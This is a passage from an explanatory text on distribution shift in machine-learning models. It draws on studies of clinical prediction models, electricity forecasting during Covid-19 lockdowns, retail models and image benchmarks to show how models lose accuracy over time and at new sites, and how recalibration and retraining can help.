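The total loss of AUROC splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The first bracket is the effect of time, which slightly improved the ranking. The second is the effect of the pipeline, which accounts for the whole loss. All these differences could be due to chance, since there were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the total difference runs from −0.033 to 0.056.

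The 2019–20 year also includes the first months of the pandemic, so Ötles and colleagues compared each month of 2020 with the same month of 2019. The model generally ranked patients better during Covid-19, except in April, when there were few cases of the bacterial infection. They suggest that stricter precautions stopped patients from catching the bacterium from each other. The remaining infections would then be mostly in people who already carried it. Those are easier to predict because they depend only on how susceptible a patient is, not on whom the patient will meet.

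Calibration got worse with time. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), rose by 0.023 with the change of year and by only 0.003 with the change of pipeline. But the predicted risks were never usable as probabilities. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so predicting the average risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007.

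A changed pipeline is a form of distribution shift because it produces different records for the same patients. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two pipelines at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. One cause was that the pipelines processed patients' location codes differently. Another was that doctors often cancel or change a drug order after placing it, so a live record can list drugs the patient never received. When the researchers replaced only the live data on past medication with the warehouse version, AUROC in the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

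A hospital that saw only the live result might have blamed the pandemic and retrained on newer warehouse data, which would not have fixed the problem. Ötles and colleagues recommend using the same processing code for both pipelines and choosing inputs that staff rarely revise. They replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses had given.

### Electricity forecasts

Electricity demand forecasting is especially useful for studying how models adapt, because actual demand is known within a day. The pandemic also caused almost pure concept shift in this field. The weather and the calendar in spring 2020 were ordinary, but people used less power than they would have under the same conditions a year earlier.

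The damage varied from place to place. Chen and colleagues compared grid operators' published forecasts for April 2019 and April 2020. In California, forecasts went from 1.28% too high to 5.39% too high, even though operators had been adjusting them by hand for a month. In Germany, they went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, a smaller error in the opposite direction. But Chen and colleagues write beneath their chart that errors grew in both places. The German figures can be consistent with this if individual errors grew but cancelled out more.

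They then tested four neural networks on the first half of May 2020 in 12 American and European regions.

| Network | Training data | Average error over the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 and 2019 | 11.4% |
| Retrained | 15 February–30 April 2020 | 11.3% |
| Retrained with mobility data | Same period | 5.4% |
| Retrained with mobility data, pooled with similar regions | Same period | 3.1% |

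Simply retraining the network on 11 weeks of data made no difference on average, and in seven of the 12 regions the retrained network did worse than the old one. The same 11 weeks were much more useful when Chen and colleagues also gave the network a measure of how much people were moving about, taken from Apple's and Google's smartphone data. Mobility was the missing variable, as furloughs were for the bank in the earlier example, and including it turned much of the concept shift into covariate shift.

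Pooling helped because regions locked down and reopened at different times. The pooled networks shared their first three layers and kept separate final layers for each region, so a network for Seattle could learn from Boston's data what happens when people start to move again.

The improvement probably looks larger than a grid operator would have seen, because the original network was a weak stand-in for the models operators use. Its error in France was 22.7%. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) used the type of model that the French supplier EDF relies on. Without any adaptation, that model's error was 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and 3.12% after that. It had the advantage of using the previous day's and previous week's demand as inputs, as well as the real temperatures, where an operator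 would have had only a forecast.

Obst and colleagues, who worked at EDF, compared several ways to adapt this model. The table gives average percentage errors.

| Forecast | September 2019–15 March 2020 | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, static | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, static, with a break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
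| Ordinary model plus changes seen in Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

A Kalman filter corrects a model's coefficients after each new observation, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the coefficients are. The static version assumes that the true coefficients never change, so their estimated uncertainty shrinks each day and the corrections get smaller. With a single coefficient, it behaves like a running average. If demand is 100 for 99 days and 80 on the next, the estimate falls only to 99.8.

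The "break" makes the filter's uncertainty large again on 16 March, when the coefficients may have jumped. The filter then gives the next observation almost full weight, so the estimate moves to about 80 at once. The real model has ten coefficients and takes longer to adjust, but the effect is the same. Specifying the date of the shock by hand cut the first month's error from 4.81% to 2.79%. A version that also allowed for continuous change reached 2.73%, the best result for any single method that month.

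Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also transferred the changes in the Italian model to the French one. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this cut the typical error by about a third, from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. In the second month, the transfer gave worse forecasts than making no adjustment, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

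The combination gives more weight to whichever forecasts have recently done well. The Saturday model's forecasts were poor, but including them still helped. They were too low and most of the others were too high, so the errors partly cancelled. Without them, the combination's error in the first month would have been 3.01% instead of 2.54%.

A lockdown can make forecasting easier. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne, which had one of the world's longest lockdowns. Models that stopped learning after the first three months of data forecast poorly during lockdown. For models that updated with every new hour of data, the lockdown was easier to predict than the period before it, perhaps because half-empty buildings use power more steadily. Three months of training data leaves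 out most of the seasons, so the fixed models would have had trouble in any year.

A network that is constantly updated can overwrite what it learned about normal times and no longer have that knowledge when normal times return. Prabowo and colleagues got better results from continual learning, a family of methods designed to keep old knowledge while adding new.

### Banks, groceries and translation

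Evidence from companies is broader but less detailed. In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About nine of them (35%) reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The answers show only whether the effect was "small" or "large", according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

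*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), the fuller report of the same survey, names rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance as likely causes. Forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower pause or reduce payments, can change the label itself, because a borrower who stops paying with the bank's permission may not count as a defaulter. Traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the problem wasn't specific to machine learning.

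The best-known figure from retail concerns Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from shops for customers. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a metric "used to evaluate how many items are found at a store" fell from 93% to 61%, then recovered to about 85% by June. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* similarly reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. The fall from 93% to 61% is often retold, less precisely, as a drop in a model's accuracy.

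The share of items found differs from the model's accuracy. It can fall because the model overestimates what is in stock, but also because customers all want toilet paper, the item most likely to have run out. The model's accuracy still affects the share, since Instacart uses the model to decide which items to offer. If the model had correctly predicted how empty the shelves were, the company would have offered less, and shoppers would have found more of what customers ordered.

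Instacart responded by training on more recent data. The company says it shortened the training window from 30 days to one week, and sometimes to three days; Vanian reports a new window of up to ten days. A shorter window contains fewer purchases but better reflects current conditions. Instacart could accept the smaller sample because its shoppers report items as found or not found with every order.

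In a later account of its system, Instacart says that its models still respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations. Staff therefore also adjust the threshold above which the app offers an item, and can do so separately for each retailer, location or type of product without retraining the models. The company also shows that cancelled orders rose during two smaller shocks, floods in New York and shortages of baby formula.

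Other accounts have no error figures. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of yoga pants and similar clothes at the retailer Stitch Fix rose by 350% in a quarter. The company's algorithms didn't predict this, and its human stylists, who make the final choice of what to send, had to compensate. Pressman also quotes a Facebook research director who said that the company's translation systems lacked the vocabulary of Covid-19.

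For translation, people could supply the missing knowledge directly. *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation for Terminology Consistency* (2021) describes how Google and Facebook produced lists of more than 300 Covid-19 terms in over 100 languages within two weeks. It is doubtful that such lists were needed for long. In *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (2021), adding a term list to translation systems made no significant difference to general translation quality on Covid-19 texts, because the systems already translated them well. That work was done a year into the pandemic, so the result doesn't contradict Facebook's experience in the first weeks.

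### When to retrain, wait or switch off

How soon retraining pays depends on how quickly the correct answers arrive and how much each one reveals. Suppose a shock moves the right prediction by b, and single observations vary around it with a standard deviation of s. Keeping the old prediction costs a squared error of b². Replacing it with the average of n new observations costs s²/n on average, so replacement is better once

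n > s² / b²

If electricity demand falls by 15% and normally varies by 3% from day to day, then s²/b² is 0.04, and a single day of new data is enough to improve on the old figure. Suppose instead that the risk of dying after surgery rises from 1% to 1.5%. For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is 0.015 × 0.985, or about 0.0148, and b² is 0.000025, so it takes about 590 patients to improve on the old figure for the overall average. To see that many patients from a group that makes up 5% of the total, the hospital would have to treat about 11,800 people. The Munich hospital had 2,251 surgical patients in the whole first wave.

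Power companies and Instacart were therefore right to adapt within days, but the surgeons in Munich couldn't have done so. A developer in the surgeons' position can instead add an input that tracks the shock, as mobility data did for electricity demand, or use knowledge of what has changed. Pooling data from other hospitals would also help if the shock affected those hospitals in the same way.

The formula applies only if the new state lasts. If it reverses, the retrained model will be off by b instead, so the old model is worth keeping. Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while after an update and comparing their results. The French forecasters' combination does this automatically, shifting weight to whichever model is currently doing better. The comparison is slow when outcomes are rare. The old Munich model recovered without intervention,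 and waiting may be the best choice when the cause is plainly temporary, such as a stop to planned operations.

Waiting is only safe if nobody relies heavily on the model in the meantime. A smaller step than retraining is to change the threshold at which users act, as Instacart did. A hospital could likewise raise the score that triggers a sepsis alert to keep the number of alerts manageable. Changing the threshold works as long as the model still ranks cases well. It would have helped less in Munich, because survivors had become more common among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

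Switching a model off makes sense when its alerts take up time that staff need for patients and nobody can check soon enough whether the alerts are right. Michigan was in that position in April 2020. Nobody measured the accuracy of the alerts, so it is unclear whether the pause spared nurses from false alarms or deprived some patients of an early warning. Wong and colleagues conclude that any hospital using such a system has to be able to assess it and turn it off quickly, which requires giving someone the authority to do so before an emergency begins.

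## Deployment to new hospitals, places and populations

When a model is used somewhere new, its cases come from groups, such as hospitals, countries or individual patients, that were not in its training data. This differs from subpopulation shift, where the training data includes all the groups. The model may do worse on the new groups than on the ones it was trained on.

Ordinary testing hides this problem because records from one group resemble each other. Suppose researchers developing a way to detect Parkinson's disease from the voice record 100 people, half of whom have the disease, ten times each. A random split puts about eight of each person's recordings in the training data and two in the test data. A model that merely recognised each speaker and remembered the diagnosis could score close to 100% on the test recordings, but it would be right about half the time on new speakers.

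A grouped split prevents this by keeping all records from one group in either the training set or the test set. The researchers would train on 80 of the people and test on the other 20, and the model that only recognises speakers would score about 50%.

The gap between the error on a random split and the error at a new hospital is usually smaller. Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital. The average stay varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 days, individual stays vary around their hospital's average with a standard deviation of 3 days, and nothing else helps predict a patient's stay. On a random split, the model can use each hospital's own average, so its mean squared error is 3² = 9. At a new hospital, it can use only the overall average, so its mean squared error is 3² + 2² = 13. The typical error therefore rises from 3.0 to 3.6 days.

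A grouped test also needs enough groups. If a model's accuracy averages 80% at five hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals, a 95% prediction range for the next hospital runs from about 65% to 95% (assuming a normal distribution). Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would barely narrow the range.

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two people with the same record of card payments. One wants to find fraud among past payments and can split them at random. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on payments made after those in the training set. Similarly, a random split may suit a bank that scores its existing customers, but not one that is about to open in another country.

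A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On two grouped datasets in BeyondArena, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between model rankings under random and grouped splits was only 0.49 and 0.60. Ignoring ties, this means the random split reversed about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons between models on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

### Schizophrenia trials

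In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials to build models that predict which patients an antipsychotic drug will help. The models used 217 variables, all known at the start of treatment, to predict whether a patient would be in remission four weeks later. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data, so the models had a better chance of transferring than they would in everyday practice.

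The researchers tested the models in four ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Patients in the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
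| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 is ordinary overfitting, which a random split was enough to expose. The rest, from 0.60 to 0.54, comes from moving to a new trial, but it is more than half of the models' small advantage over guessing.

Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off for predicting remission, and remission rates ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% among patients in their first episode. A model trained on one trial might therefore put nearly all the patients in another trial on the same side of the cut-off and score 0.5, even if it ranked them fairly well. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which needs no cut-off.

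They suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the data lacked important facts such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depended on the trial itself. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of that trial's recruitment rules, because they were the same for every patient in it.

Other schizophrenia models have transferred to new groups of patients. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), researchers trained separate models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%, about the same as within each group. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that the number of inputs affects how well models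 generalise. Models with 33 informative inputs generalised after training on only 384 patients, but models that also had many uninformative inputs did not, even with 1,414 patients. Using fewer than 217 inputs might also have helped in the five trials.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Splitting data by patient isn't enough to test a model that will move between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split, and also tested the networks on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUROC on each set of test images.

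| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new patients from those sources and 0.815 in Indiana. This drop overstates the loss from moving, because the pooled score was inflated. The same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital helped the network rank the pooled images, but this shortcut didn't help within a single hospital. The Indiana score is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

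Comparing each network with a local one on the same images is more informative. The NIH network scored 0.107 lower than the local network on Mount Sinai's images, while the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 lower than the local network on the NIH's images.

Zech and colleagues then tested the effect of the pneumonia rates directly. They drew training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied each source's share of the cases. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 at the new site in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

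Patients and images can differ even within one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images had inverted colours. A network could distinguish the two departments' images perfectly. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, so even a model developed and used only at Mount Sinai could use scanner differences to help predict pneumonia.

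### Three Dutch intensive care units

Models can transfer well from one hospital to another but not in the opposite direction. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) exchanged models between Amsterdam University Medical Center and two other Dutch hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad.

| Test hospital | Its own model | Amsterdam's model | OLVG's model | Maasstad's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
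| Amsterdam | 76.5 | – | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| OLVG | 74.0 | 71.0 | – | 68.9 |
| Maasstad | 70.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 | – |

OLVG's model did almost as well at Maasstad as Maasstad's own model, but Maasstad's model did about 5 points worse at OLVG than the local one. The researchers suggest this is because OLVG treats patients like Maasstad's as well as others whom Maasstad rarely sees.

The model trained at Amsterdam scored 76.5 there but 69.2 at Maasstad, a drop of 7.3 points. A model trained at Maasstad scored only 1.7 points higher there, at 70.9, so most of the drop came from patients who were harder to predict. At Amsterdam, using a local model instead of one trained elsewhere gained much more, between 6 and 7 points.

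### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, which produced the surge of sepsis alerts in spring 2020, later did poorly in an outside test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

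Epic, the developer, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital. By Michigan's standard, it might have scored just as badly at the hospitals where Epic developed it.

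In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adapted it beforehand.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
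| Visits with sepsis in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site, and about as well as Epic had reported. The first version's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But the same patient score meant different things at different sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have missed more than 40% of them with Emory's alert threshold of 37.

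Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. This fits the table, where the two sites with the most cases in the emergency department had the highest AUROC. Laboratory routines also matter because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

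Local adaptation may not be essential for a good AUROC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local adaptation on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They used the highest score from each stay, or from the eight hours before sepsis if it occurred, and found an AUROC of 0.86. Their definition of sepsis differed somewhat from the one in the four-system study, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

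The unit of analysis made a bigger difference. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, hour by hour, whether the model could predict sepsis in the next eight hours, AUROC averaged only 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital comparing its results with another's should therefore check that both used the same unit of analysis before attributing a difference to its patients or equipment.

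### Fairness at a new site

A model can keep its average accuracy at a new site while its performance becomes less equal across patient groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task, training method and settings. They then tested the networks on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

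The study measured fairness by the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. With ordinary training, the network for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several training methods nearly closed such gaps on new images from Boston, with little loss of AUROC.

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. This pattern did not hold consistently for fairness. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the link was positive but weak.

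A shift can raise a model's error rate more for one group than for another. One network, trained on images from Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared ill men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer without data from the new site should choose a network. Choosing one whose internal features revealed less about a patient's age, sex or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. Such networks had smaller gaps at the new sites, on average over 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and characteristic. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹⁰, is too small for 42 comparisons and probably comes from treating repeated resamples as separate observations, so the evidence for the rule is weaker than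 the p-value suggests.

Pretraining on large collections of images and text has not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested such a model on five X-ray datasets from different countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than in radiologists' diagnoses.

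### Outside medicine

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects such tests from several fields, including medicine. In one task, a network learned to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. With ordinary training, it was 93.2% accurate on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital. In another task, a network identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Its macro F1 score, which gives each species equal weight, fell from 47.0 at the camera locations used in training to 31.0 at new ones. These are baselines from 2021, so they don't show what current models can achieve.

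A model's performance can change even when it moves between regions of one country. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues used US census data to predict income and other outcomes, and found that results varied widely when a model trained in one state was used in another. A model adjusted to treat groups equally in its home state also did not necessarily do so elsewhere, much as with the X-rays. The 10-point loss between California and Puerto Rico, described earlier, comes from the same kind of data.

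Object recognition is also less accurate for poorer households. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial services on photographs of household items from many countries. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with an income below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 100 newer models and still found accuracy differences of 7 to 20 points between world regions. The gap was more than three times as large for the models that were most accurate on average as for the least accurate.

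### Pretrained tabular models on unseen groups

Most of the data in hospitals and banks are in tables, and a new kind of model, the tabular foundation model, has changed how developers work with them. It has already learned from many other tables, so when a user gives it the training rows together with the new ones, it makes predictions without further training.

BeyondArena tests whether these models work under shift. It keeps 142 of the 1,128 datasets examined and splits each one randomly, by time or by group, depending on the dataset's intended use. It compares 11 models, including three tabular foundation models, decision-tree methods such as XGBoost, and conventional neural networks such as RealMLP.

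The foundation models were strongest on small datasets and random splits. They were competitive on temporal splits with up to 100,000 training rows, but they performed worse than tuned decision-tree models and conventional neural networks on grouped splits.

Size could have explained this, since foundation models also do poorly on very large tables. In a regression predicting the best foundation model's rank from each dataset's properties, the only significant properties were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. The apparent weakness on temporal data came from size, because 57% of the temporal datasets were that large, compared with 8% of the rest.

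The comparison was not quite even. The conventional models had up to 25 settings to choose from and could combine several of them, while the foundation models ran with default settings. The benchmark also removed or replaced the column that identifies the group, and one foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, improved substantially when given the original column. Several of the benchmark's creators helped develop TabPFN or a rival foundation model, so they had little reason to exaggerate the foundation models' weakness, though one also helped develop RealMLP.

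*Beyond IID* ranks the models against each other. A model that comes first on a grouped dataset may still lose much of its accuracy on new groups, so a developer needs to check its error as well as its rank.

### People, equipment, recording practice and base rates

Failures at a new site can have at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

| What differs | Example | Typical effect | What may help |
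|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Patients at specialist hospitals develop sepsis later, during longer stays | The model ranks cases less well | Training data from similar patients, or further inputs |
| The equipment | Two departments use different X-ray scanners | Similar patients produce different inputs | Standardised inputs, and a test on each device |
| Recording practice | One hospital counts sepsis by billing codes, another by clinical signs | The same label or input has a different meaning | Shared definitions |
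| The base rate | A complication is rarer at the new hospital | Risks are too high or too low, but ranking may survive | A corrected base rate |

In practice, several of them usually change together. Zech and colleagues attributed Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate to two causes. Most of its X-rays came from inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labeling criteria were also broader, since an image was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

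Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested three published health models on other datasets. The score of a skin lesion classifier fell from 92% to 74%, and that of a lung sound classifier from 78.5% to 2.1%. The researchers took these drops as evidence that models are sensitive to new devices and surroundings, but none of their tests isolates the effect of the equipment. Guessing at random among the four lung sounds would score about 25%, so 2.1% suggests a systematic mismatch, perhaps in the format or the labels. The third model, for Parkinson's disease, dropped from 82% to 27% on recordings of healthy people imitating patients.

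A changed base rate is easier to recognise. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model's AUROC was 0.708 at its development site and 0.718 in 100 patients elsewhere, but its predicted risks were much too high for the new patients because the complication was less common among them. This pattern matches label shift. Multiplying the predicted odds by about 0.35 would correct the predictions, lowering a risk of 50% to about 26%.

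### Local recalibration

Many researchers reply that a model doesn't have to transfer perfectly, because a hospital can adjust it with a small amount of its own data. The usual method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to local outcomes:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or brings them closer together. If the complication is merely rarer, b stays at 1 and only a changes, as with lung inflammation. If the inputs predict the outcome less well than before, b is below 1.

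This takes fairly little data. The standard error of a is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p is the share with the outcome. With 100 patients and 25 cases, it is about 0.23. For lung inflammation, that is precise enough to be confident that the predicted odds were too high, though they could have been too high by a factor of anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.5. If only 2% of patients have the outcome, the same precision requires about 1,000 patients.

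Like the base-rate correction for label shift, recalibration doesn't change the ranking of patients if b is positive, so it can't improve AUROC. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* (2026) reports an example, using an existing model that predicts whether a tumour will disappear after treatment. The model's AUROC was 0.78 in an earlier outside test, but only 0.62 in 348 patients at a new site. Recalibration with a = −1.35 and b = 0.57 turned a risk of 50% into about 21%. The average predicted risk was then right, but AUROC stayed at 0.62, and nearly all the patients had a predicted risk between 12% and 31%.

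Fitting a new model with the same six inputs to the local patients didn't help either. Its AUROC was 0.60 after a correction for overfitting. At this site, those six inputs carried little information about the outcome, so the old coefficients were not the main problem. A better model would probably need different inputs.

In other cases, local data do improve the ranking. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) lists a model of septic shock whose AUROC at an outside hospital rose to about 0.82 after further training on that hospital's data. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models for sepsis after surgery, found that the performance of some models changed markedly at new hospitals while that of others remained stable, and that one model improved after being adapted to local records. It adds that hospitals must retest adapted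 models. In object recognition, Richards and colleagues reduced the gap between regions by more than two thirds by retraining only the last layer on more representative images.

*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) argues for locally developed software to detect tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in Southern Africa, because systems trained on other populations perform worse there and do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged. If miners' lungs look different from those in the training data, adjusting the predicted risks afterwards can't make the network recognise features it never learned.

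Routine recalibration can also hide a fault. For example, if a hospital records a blood value in a different unit from the one used to train the model, the predicted risks may be too high. Lowering all the predictions would correct the average but leave individual predictions wrong, whereas converting the unit would fix both. It is therefore worth looking for the cause before fitting a and b.

The hospitals that most need help may have too few cases to adjust a model on their own. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026) studies this problem in a network of one large urban hospital and two smaller ones in mostly rural areas of Tennessee, and proposes enlarging the local data artificially. Hospitals could also borrow data from similar hospitals, but *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on how to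 decide which hospitals are similar. The nearest hospital isn't always the best choice, since patients in London may have more in common with those in Paris than with those in North East England.

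## Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

Before a shift, developers can usually judge models only by their in-distribution accuracy. Theoretical bounds like Ben-David and colleagues' allow two models with equal accuracy before a shift to differ widely after it. In experiments on image classifiers, though, the most accurate models before a shift are often the most accurate after it, even when all of them lose accuracy.

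### New test sets from the old recipe

The earliest evidence came from a check on two image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for about a decade, so they might have been selecting designs that happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets with the original methods. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same source collection. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and had paid online workers check them under nearly the same instructions.

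Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The team's earlier *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had reported drops of 4 to 10 points. The order of the models hardly changed, as these examples from the 2019 experiment show:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
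| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting were the cause, later models' gains should have shrunk on new images, because those models had gone through more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that overfitting had caused a similar drop in every model.

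### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. For each ImageNet candidate, they knew the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that the image showed a given class. They built the main test set to match the selection frequencies of the original images, and two easier sets from the same candidates.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
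|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images above 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
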